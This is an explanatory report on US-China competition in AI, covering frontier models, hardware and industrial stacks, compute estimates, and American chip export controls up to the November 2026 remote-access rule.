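# The United States, China and AI: who leads in hardware and models, and whether the competition is a race

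## How AI became a contest between the United States and China

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. American firms have had the stronger models for years, but Chinese firms have moved much closer since early 2025, even though American rules keep the best chips out of China. China is also well ahead in some of the industries that supply AI or use it, such as mineral refining and factory robotics. Politicians in Washington usually describe the competition as a race that one country will win.

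### Making and running a model

Most of the systems in question are large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A model is a neural network, in practice a very large set of numbers that determine how an input becomes an output. These numbers are the model's parameters, and most of them are weights, which set how strongly one part of the network acts on the next. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached by a given date.

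*Training* sets a model's parameters, the numbers inside its network, in two stages. In pretraining, the developer runs huge quantities of text, and often images, audio and video, through the network, has it guess the next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of guesses to reduce the errors. This gives the model broad knowledge but does not yet make it a good assistant. In post-training, the developer adjusts the parameters again, using people's ratings of the model's answers, worked examples and practice tasks. The two stages draw on different resources, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, explains in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Pretraining a flagship model takes a great deal of computing power. Data from other models matter more directly in post-training, so distillation, the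 practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, fits naturally there.

Running the finished model for users is called *inference*. Every answer takes new computation, so developers keep paying for computing after training ends, and they usually charge by the token. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, its top model since November 2026, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese weekly digest.

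*Compute* means the computing power available for both jobs. Much of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. Developers link thousands of them in data centres, which need electricity to run and cool the chips. Governments care about chips and power plants because models tend to become more capable when developers train them with more compute, more data or more parameters, a pattern engineers call scaling laws. The vocabulary is now political enough that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress on trade and security with China, has compiled a guide to it, the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026).

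Developers release finished models in two ways. A *closed* model stays on servers that the developer controls, and users reach it through an app or an API, an interface through which one program calls another. An *open-weight* model is one whose parameters anyone can download, then run and modify if they have the hardware. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, put the parameters of its Kimi K3.1 Pro online on 4 November 2026. According to a Vietnamese article, CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the file takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and running it requires a server with something like eight specialised Nvidia graphics cards. A university or a company can manage that, but a household cannot.

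Open-weight developers usually keep their training data and methods private, so their models are less open than "open source" ones. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reserves "open source" for models whose code, weights and training data are all public. Chinese usage is looser. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), a state-media article from People's Daily Online, calls K3.1 Pro the largest open-source model in the world and explains that "open source" here primarily means open weights.

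### AGI, superintelligence and "SI"

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI at least as capable as skilled people in nearly all cognitive work. Definitions vary, and there is no agreed test for whether a system qualifies. Michael Froman's definition in *China, the United States, and the AI Race* is stricter than most because it also requires the AI to improve itself. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and he left users to decide whether they agreed (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

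Researchers use the word *superintelligence* for future AI that would be far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work, and some use it as a warning. The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'* cites David Krueger, an AI professor who uses the word for AI so far beyond human ability that controlling it would be very difficult and perhaps impossible.

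On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". The full text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Mondaq's legal commentary *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) points out that SI covers whatever federal law already defined as AI, namely machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. This would include a spam filter. When VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, writes of "Chinese SI models", it means products such as Kimi, and the term does not imply that they are superhuman.

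### The main developers

Five American companies do most of the work at the frontier of AI. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, Meta makes Muse and SpaceXAI makes Grok. SpaceX announced in February 2026 that it was buying SpaceXAI, then called xAI, and gave the unit its current name in July. It may rename the unit again, since Elon Musk has promised "SpaceXSI" in line with the president's order. InfoCom's *Ο Τραμπ χαρακτηρίζει «εχθρούς» όσους επιμένουν στον όρο «τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»* (2026) describes these changes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had released 44 major models in 2026 by 18 November, 12 of them in the previous six weeks, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026).

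China's field is more crowded. DeepSeek (whose models share its name), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai (GLM), are specialist AI companies. Alibaba (Qwen), Tencent (Hunyuan, lately shortened to Hy), Baidu (ERNIE) and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, are internet companies that also build models. Three more large firms have joined from elsewhere in the technology industry, and The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all deciding to build language models from scratch.

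Chinese developers publish their models' weights more often than American ones do, but there are exceptions on both sides. OpenAI has an open-weight family called gpt-oss. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, a Korean comparison of the new Chinese models, notes that Alibaba announced plans in August 2026 to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, then released its successor, Qwen4-Max, three months later with no plan to open it.

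### From the 2017 plan to the chip rule of 2026

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

The most consequential American measure came five years later, on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Less than eight weeks after that, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the technology behind the restrictions became a consumer product.

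In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with American ones at lower cost, and share prices fell around the world. R1 was the first time a Chinese developer had shown it could challenge the American lead, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The release also raised doubts about how well the chip controls were working, since they had been in effect for more than two years.

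Six months later, on 23 July 2025, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which remains the fullest official American statement of the idea that AI is a race. Its introduction compares the contest with the space race and argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The White House counts more than 90 measures in the plan, according to the Russian text of its statement in 1news.az's *Белый дом*. They come under three headings: faster innovation, the building of AI infrastructure at home, and leadership abroad. The plan called for a review of regulations that hinder American AI and the removal of onerous ones, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It also called for more electricity for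 data centres, firmer enforcement of the chip controls, exports of American AI systems to allies, and encouragement for open-weight models so that foreign users build on American ones. The plan names dominance as the goal but does not specify a capability or date at which the United States would have won.

Beijing's main AI policy of the same summer instead emphasised spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life. The State Council issued guidelines for this programme, called "AI Plus", in August 2025.

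Even so, the language of racing hardened in Washington. A November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission, a government science programme, opened with the claim that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*, 2025). On 19 November 2026, another Commerce Department rule took effect, aimed at a gap in the earlier ones. Chinese developers had been renting advanced American chips in data centres outside China, so they did not have to import any. Operators now need a licence to rent large amounts of this computing power to Chinese developers.

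### The leading models in late 2026

The companies released the following models within four weeks of each other. Most of the release dates come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which took them from the companies' announcements. The dates for Moonshot and Tencent come from CafeF.

| Developer | Country | Model | Release in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Closed |
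| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | Closed |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Closed |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | Open since 4 November |
| Tencent | China | Hy4 | 4 November | Promised, no date |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max | 16 November | Closed |

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one testing firm's combined score from many tests, with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The Russian article *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57. All four models are American. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2 and claimed that it beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of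 professional tasks, at 5% of the cost. FORSMILE cautions that OpenAI chose the terms of that comparison.

Claims about the newest Chinese models need the same care. Most of their scores come from the developers, and CafeF found no independent tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Hy4 or Baidu's new ERNIE when it compared them in early November. Alibaba initially published no scores for Qwen4-Max. Tencent acknowledged that Hy4 is still far behind the best closed models.

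A model's ranking can change quickly. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index shortly after its release in July 2026. By mid-September it was ninth, according to ABC News. It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released newer models.

The next Chinese flagship models may be late. In November, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model, but not the larger GLM-5.5 it had planned for the same month. One source expected the new chip rule to delay GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and fears the gap could grow to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Both accounts describe internal expectations and come from unnamed people in a Reuters story published by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten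 Chinese AI model development*. The companies have not confirmed them.

### Who leads, in what, and whether being first matters

Commentary on the two countries often conflates three questions. The answer to who leads depends partly on timing. In September 2026 Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile". In December Kyle Chan expected it to widen in the near term. The new chip rule came between their two assessments, so they may not disagree.

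Which country leads also depends on the field, with the United States ahead in models and China in factory robots. Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, suspects that the United States may be pursuing the wrong goal while China follows a different course.

Whether being first matters is a separate question, which a ranking of models cannot answer. Froman quotes an estimate from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, that China was three to six months behind, and asks what could happen in that time to put the winner in a categorically different position. A six-month lead will seem unimportant to people who think very little could happen, even if the estimate is exact, but those who expect AI to start improving itself at some point have a reason to think six months could be enough.

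## The industrial stack and the cognitive stack

Engineers call a group of technologies a *stack* when each layer depends on the layer beneath it. A chatbot needs a model, the model needs a data centre, and the data centre needs chips and electricity. The *industrial stack* is the physical side of AI: minerals, electricity, chips, data centres, factories and robots. The *cognitive stack* is the models and the software around them, plus the data, methods and research talent that produce them.

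Analysts draw the line between the industrial stack and the cognitive stack in different places. The closest thing to an established name for the physical side comes from venture capital. McEntush (2025), in *The Electro-Industrial Stack Will Move the World*, describes a family of technologies that let machines behave like software: processed minerals and metals, batteries, power electronics (components that convert and regulate electric current), motors, and compute. A day later, McCormick and D'Amico published an essay on much the same thing, which they called the "Electric Stack". Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, also uses that name and argues that China has mastered the stack while the United States is giving it up. These writers are describing electric machines in general, since electric cars, drones and robots share most of their parts. McEntush works for Andreessen Horowitz,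 which invests in companies that make such machines, so his employer stands to gain if America takes his advice and builds more of them.

It is useful for analysts to treat the physical side separately from the models because it changes far more slowly. A mine for rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, takes about eight years to open outside China, according to an International Energy Agency estimate cited in Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (August 2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, said that an American data centre takes about three years from breaking ground to a working supercomputer (Fortune, 2025). Leading developers release new models every few months. A country that is short of a mineral will probably still be short of it several model generations later, but a developer that lags on a training technique may catch up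 as soon as someone publishes it.

The physical and intangible sides also seem to have different leaders. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) gives the United States the lead in software and the commercial ecosystem, and China the lead in physical AI, meaning AI that works through machines such as robots. Caixin Global's *America and China's Two-Track AI Race* (2025), a Chinese commentary, goes further and calls the two countries' advantages "non-overlapping". But the advantages do overlap. AI chips are physical products, and Nvidia alone accounts for roughly half of those installed worldwide, according to Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026), while Chinese developers compete hard in models. Each country is strong in parts of both stacks, so an analyst's verdict on who is ahead depends a good deal on which parts they list.

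### Rival ways of dividing AI

*AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (Huang, 2026) divides AI into five layers, with energy at the bottom, followed by chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Infrastructure covers land, construction, cooling and power delivery, as well as the systems that make tens of thousands of processors work as one machine. Applications are the products people pay for, such as drug discovery platforms and self-driving cars. Each application depends on every layer beneath it, and Huang regards energy as the binding constraint on how much AI the system can produce.

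Huang's scheme adds electricity to a debate that is often about chips and models, and it allows a comparison layer by layer. In December 2025 he said the United States led in advanced chips and frontier models, while China had twice the energy capacity, built faster and dominated open-source AI, according to Business Today's *Jensen Huang Breaks Down AI* (2025). But his scheme has no layer for minerals, and it combines chip design and manufacture, although different places lead in each. Huang also sells chips to the owners of data centres, and he argues in his essay that they still have trillions of dollars' worth of infrastructure to build.

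Rhodium Group, an American research firm, uses a longer list of eight layers: critical raw materials (including magnets and batteries), energy, semiconductors, cloud infrastructure, AI models, connectivity networks, connected devices, and digital applications and services. It criticises the shorter list common in Washington (semiconductors, frontier models and cloud infrastructure) because that list "disproportionately flatters areas of US strength". Companies are now spending on chips and data centres, but Rhodium expects the contest of the 2030s to depend more on machines that connect to networks and work in factories. China is already strong in the materials, wireless equipment and devices this would require.

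The criticism is persuasive about minerals, which every version of AI needs. It is less persuasive about networks and devices if most of the value of AI stays in software that runs in data centres, because the short list will then have left out less than Rhodium thinks. It also applies only partly to Huang, who says China is ahead in the bottom layer of his stack.

Rhodium scores each layer from 0 to 4 by market share. It finds China dominant in raw materials and ahead in energy, and a bloc it calls the G7+ dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. The G7+ consists of the G7 countries, the rest of the EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. The United States alone would look much weaker in semiconductors. Rhodium acknowledges this, and considers China the only country with a credible path to high self-sufficiency across all eight layers. Members of the bloc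 do not always agree about China, however, so their combined market share is a poor guide to whether they would act together.

*Tech Edge* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sorts technologies into four types by how widely industries can apply them and how complex they are to produce. *Stack* technologies, a narrower use of the word than in this section, include AI and advanced chips. *Precision* technologies include jet engines and lithography machines, which print circuits on chips. *Production* technologies include high-end machine tools, and *base* technologies include rare earths, batteries, steel and aluminium.

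CSIS puts AI models and advanced chips in one category, rather than separating them into cognitive and industrial stacks, because both depend on deep capital markets, research networks and companies that can organise a platform for others to build on. Base technologies instead need processing plants and coordinated supply chains. CSIS gives the United States the lead in stack and precision technologies and China the lead in base technologies. In high-end machine tools, it puts Japan and the European Union ahead of both countries.

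Writing about robots often uses a simpler contrast between American brains and Chinese bodies. VnExpress' *US vs. China* attributes this contrast to experts, but notes that eight of the 14 robots in one Nvidia display were American-made. The investment bank Morgan Stanley makes a more careful distinction, sorting its list of 100 companies in the humanoid robot business into brain, body and integrators. The brain group includes makers of semiconductors as well as of AI models, according to Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *SZ robotics firm makes Morgan Stanley’s ‘Humanoid 100’ list* (2025), so a "brain" in this sense is partly hardware.

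JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) treats the division as a difference in strategy. In its account, the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, while China is betting that wide adoption and the use of AI in physical systems will matter more. This difference helps explain why the two governments spend money on different things. It does not show which strategy is better, and a country can pursue both.

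### Hard cases

Advanced chips show how much the schemes differ.

| Scheme | Parts | Where an advanced AI chip goes |
|---|---|---|
| Two stacks | Industrial, cognitive | Industrial |
| Huang | Energy, chips, infrastructure, models, applications | A layer of its own |
| Rhodium Group | Raw materials, energy, semiconductors, cloud, models, connectivity, devices, applications | Semiconductors, alongside older chips and chipmaking equipment |
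| CSIS | Stack, precision, production, base | Stack, alongside AI models |
| Brains and bodies | Brain, body, integrators | Brain, alongside AI models |

Nvidia designs its chips in California but is *fabless*, meaning other companies manufacture them. Its main supplier is Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest *foundry*, or contract chipmaker. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission notes that only the Dutch company ASML produces these machines. Two American companies and Germany's Siemens control 85% of the market for chip design software.

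The finished chip belongs in the industrial stack, but designing it is more like writing software than running a factory. The American lead in chips is largely a lead in design, together with good relations with the places that do the rest of the work. China lacks this advantage, but the United States could lose it through events in Taiwan, and McEntush considers the whole American stack exposed until the country has its own leading-edge factories.

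**A data centre** is plainly industrial, and Huang calls the large ones "AI factories". It is harder to decide which country it should count towards. When a Chinese developer rents American chips abroad, the building is in one country, the chips come from a company in another, and the resulting model is Chinese. Counting by location, owner or user would each give a different answer. Rhodium Group adds up capacity by company, which would count an American firm's servers in India as American. This is a sensible measure of who controls the infrastructure, but it can understate the compute that Chinese developers have access to.

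Huang places humanoid robots in his top layer, as AI applications with bodies. Rhodium's nearest category is connected devices, where it compares how many each side can produce. It makes more sense to classify the parts separately than the robot as a whole. The motors, batteries, screws and reducers (gearboxes that reduce speed to increase force) are industrial, and Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* finds few American alternatives for them. Rhodium estimates that a single humanoid may also contain about 1,000 chips of older types.

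The model that controls a robot belongs to the cognitive stack, but unlike a chatbot, it has to guide a machine through surroundings that keep changing. *Physical AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that this requires a mature base of software, hardware and data that does not yet exist at scale. The American lead in language models is therefore weak evidence of a lead in models that control robots. Working robots can supply some of the missing data, so a country with many of them can use its industrial strength to build cognitive strength.

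When an open-weight Chinese model runs on Huawei chips, the model clearly belongs to the cognitive stack and the chips to the industrial stack. Both are Chinese, but Huawei relies on the foundry SMIC, whose production lines depend heavily on foreign machines, and the US government maintains that Huawei's chips contain American technology. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. American rules now ban its sale to China, and Rhodium Group expects Huawei to need a domestic supply once its limited foreign stock runs out. The model may also have foreign inputs if its developer trained it on rented American chips or on the outputs of an American model.

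A Chinese model with open weights can run on Nvidia hardware in Texas, so a customer can adopt Chinese AI without buying a Chinese chip. This helps China spread its AI abroad despite its chip industry's weakness in foreign markets, but it also means that a popular model does not automatically bring in orders for Huawei.

### Why a lead in one stack does not carry over to the other

The stacks are tightly connected, so a shortage near the bottom can spread upwards. Germanium, which producers make in tiny quantities as a by-product of zinc, goes into the glass cores of fibre-optic cables. A rack of AI chips can need dozens of times more fibre than a rack of ordinary servers. China produces about 79% of the world's germanium and restricted exports in 2023 in response to American chip controls. Rhodium Group warns that a germanium shortage could stall data-centre construction, which would delay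 the models that developers plan to train there.

Strength in one industry can also spread to others. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025) argues that Chinese policy has created an "industrial commons", a shared pool of suppliers and skills that any Chinese firm can use. China's electric car industry, for example, grew out of the country's large car industry and its experience with batteries for consumer electronics. The same skills are useful for drones and robots, but they do not transfer to every industry. CSIS points out that China still has no certified commercial jet engine in flight, although Beijing has prioritized developing one for years.

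China's electricity supply is the clearest example of an advantage that may go unused, because the country lacks the chips to use the power. Rhodium projects that by 2030 China could power the equivalent of 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware. Huawei's flagship system needs about 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power, which cuts the figure to roughly 110 gigawatts, but even that would be enough to match the American total.

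The American advantage in computing power has not fully carried over to models either. American AI firms spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. Yet Chinese firms narrowed the gap in model capability, which Rhodium attributes to better algorithms, distillation, evasion of export controls and loopholes in the rules. Several of these depend on access to American chips or models, so tighter rules could make the hardware advantage matter more. Spending is also an imperfect guide to training capacity, because some American data centres serve customers rather than train new models.

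Turning good models into industrial strength is at least as difficult. A model can help an engineer design a part, but someone still has to test it, build the production line and train the workers. CSIS calls this stage between laboratory and market the "missing middle" and regards it as America's main weakness, because the country invents things and then lets competitors learn how to make them cheaply.

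Neither government can easily end this dependence on the other. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* adds finance as another form of dependence, because Chinese industrial policy lowers the market value of Chinese firms and access to American capital partly offsets this. In August 2026 Congress was considering the MATCH Act, a bill to make allies such as the Netherlands and Japan stop servicing the advanced chipmaking machines that China already has. Without maintenance the machines would degrade and eventually fail. Rhodium thinks China could retaliate by withholding tungsten, molybdenum or magnets, which manufacturers need to build chipmaking machines for everyone else.

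## Chips, electricity and computing power

Producing computing power takes several steps. A company designs a chip, a foundry makes it, a memory maker supplies fast storage, a packaging plant joins the two, and engineers wire thousands of these chips together in a building with enough electricity to run them. The scarcest of these inputs limits total computing power. In late 2026, the main limit is chips in China and electricity in the United States.

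### From a design to a working data centre

A chip's designer decides how to arrange the billions of transistors, or tiny switches, that do its arithmetic. Nvidia is well ahead of Huawei in design. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* compares Nvidia's Rubin R200 with Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT. Rubin can reach 50 petaflops in inference (one petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second). The 950DT reaches 2 petaflops with the low-precision numbers that developers often use for inference. Rubin's peak speed is therefore 25 times the 950DT's, though real workloads rarely reach either peak. Part of the gap comes from manufacturing, since Nvidia can use processes that Huawei cannot.

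A foundry prints the design onto a silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts it into *dies*, the bare chips. The industry names each generation of the process in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser, more efficient chips. Huawei and the foundry SMIC have built some capacity at 7 nanometres. Rhodium Group estimates that TSMC's capacity below 7 nanometres is more than 11 times as large as theirs. TSMC and Samsung are already moving most of their advanced production to 2 nanometres and below. Export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China, so SMIC can use smaller processes only by accepting a much lower *yield*, the share of dies that work.

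Forecasts of Huawei's output vary widely because they depend on the yield and on how much 7-nanometre capacity goes to AI instead of smartphones. Rhodium calculates that China could make enough dies for about 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027 if yields are poor and a quarter of that capacity goes to AI. With a 50% yield and half of the capacity, the figure rises above 6 million. Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Even in the optimistic forecast, Huawei would match that number about two years later, with weaker chips.

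Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, hold roughly 85% of the world market, and the American company Micron has the rest. China's main hope is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which aimed to begin mass production in 2026 of HBM3, an older type than the HBM4 used in Rubin. Rhodium considers CXMT's ability to do so unproven. 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit concerned about AI risk, reports that only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 use Chinese-made memory, while the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. A shortage of memory could therefore limit Huawei's output even if SMIC does well.

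Packaging joins the processor and its memory on a single base, close enough for data to move between them quickly. TSMC does this for Nvidia with a process called CoWoS. China has a large industry for ordinary packaging, but packaging AI chips requires much greater precision. A packaging plant also needs both parts at once, so a memory shortage holds up finished processors.

Huawei probably comes closest to Nvidia in networking, which lets many chips work as one machine. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips to make up for each chip being weaker, while Nvidia's rival GB200 NVL72 links 72. By Tom's Hardware's figures, Huawei's 950DT is much closer to Nvidia's Rubin in link speed than in computing speed.

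The last step is powering and cooling the chips. Transformers lower the grid's voltage to a usable level, other equipment converts the electricity for the chips, and cooling systems remove the heat. China has far more spare electricity than the United States, but Huawei's approach uses a lot of it.

### How much compute each country has

According to 80,000 Hours, the United States *makes* about 50 times as much AI computing power as China and *has* roughly 16 times as much. The second ratio is smaller because much of China's compute comes from American chips, which Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent abroad. This ratio compares whole countries, so it does not mean that each leading American developer has 16 times the compute of its Chinese rival. 80,000 Hours does not define the ratio, but the ratio probably includes rented chips because the organization's account of Chinese compute includes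 them.

The two figures appear consistent. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of Chinese compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027. If China had only the remaining third, a ratio of 16 to 1 would become 48 to 1, close to the 50-to-1 ratio in production. This calculation is rough because it mixes a forecast with a current estimate, and new chips with chips already installed, but it gives an idea of how heavily Chinese developers rely on American hardware.

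An older estimate shows a smaller gap. According to Rhodium, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, put the American share of world AI compute at 75% in April 2025 and the Chinese share at 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. The gap has probably grown since then, because American firms have spent far more on data centres. But Epoch based its estimate on a study of AI supercomputers and may not have counted the same machines as the newer estimate, so the two ratios are not good evidence that the American lead tripled in under two years. The American lead in models is about six months, according to 80,000 Hours, which is much smaller than either ratio might suggest.

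### What the export controls restrict

Chinese developers would like to buy enough chips to end the shortage, but American export controls prevent this. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. Sellers need a licence to export chips above a certain performance level, and BIS reviews many applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it will normally refuse them.

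The October 2022 rules covered supercomputers as well as chips and chipmaking machines, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, or with a Chinese parent, wherever they take delivery. That requirement still applied in June 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In December 2024 BIS added certain kinds of high-bandwidth memory to the controls. The controls also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so they can apply to a Taiwanese foundry.

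The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after industry and allied governments objected.

The United States then relaxed the controls on the H200, an Nvidia chip from the generation before Blackwell. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar or weaker chips with case-by-case review. Chips qualify if their *total processing performance* (TPP) is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and the H200's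 is about 16,000.

The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from chips for American users. Shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number shipped to users in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The easier review applies only to deliveries in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same chips for a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia, still faces a presumption of denial, perhaps because the US government expected a data centre there to be harder to monitor.

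The US government was to receive 25% of the H200 sales, according to a newspaper column republished by Head Topics as *Trump administration blacklists Megaspeed and tightens Nvidia chip export rules to China*. Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying the chips in order to protect its own chip industry, 80,000 Hours reports. Chinese companies still needed hardware, and in 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards normally used for gaming and design, which fall just under the export limits.

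### Smuggling, renting and the Megaspeed affair

Smugglers have replaced the Nvidia labels on advanced chips with those of an invented brand. 80,000 Hours says one network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips this way. It considers renting chips abroad a bigger source of computing power for Chinese companies than smuggling. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle, ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway, and most of the rented compute is in Southeast Asia.

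In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia to train a model on about 300 rented servers. Sending the training data over the internet could have taken months, so they carried it in suitcases, each holding 15 hard drives. They planned to fly home with the finished model. The chips stayed in Malaysia, so a customs search for chips would have found none.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that runs data centres in Southeast Asia, became the subject of a political scandal over accusations that it transferred Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export rules. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and Nvidia put it on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*.

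American intelligence agencies believe that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset, which China denies. She took a controlling stake in the company in 2023 and left in August 2025, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*. Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, admitted to an affair with her and resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November after President Trump intervened. The same day, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, so American companies need a licence to sell it technology such as AI chips.

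The affair matters for the controls because the government took so long to act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said other agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months but that "Commerce has the pen". A control's effectiveness depends on the department that enforces it, and the departments disagreed. Nvidia's position is also unsettled. The column republished by Head Topics reports that, during the eleven days when Huang was gone, the company said it would stop selling H200s to China, but it does not explain whether the company kept to that decision after he returned.

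### The rule of November 2026

The government released its rule on rented chips four days after Huang resigned. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, an unusual admission for an agency's press release.

Since 19 November, the rule has required a licence when a supplier knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that this threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips running at full power. At the usual eight chips per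 server, the 300 servers in Malaysia would have held about 2,400 chips, more than three times the threshold.

Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between sites that share work, because the rule counts "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that a data centre with chips already installed may need permission if it starts serving Chinese customers on this scale. Operators that were already doing so must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. Commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to users, are exempt.

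The government also issued a rule that formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule but restored a similar control on physical shipments to five countries. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements.

Suppliers have to find out who their customers' customers are. "Knowledge" in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. A customer's refusal to provide information counts as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Before the rule came out, Nvidia told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New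 US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. That condition would have allowed nearly half of a very large data centre to serve Chinese developers.

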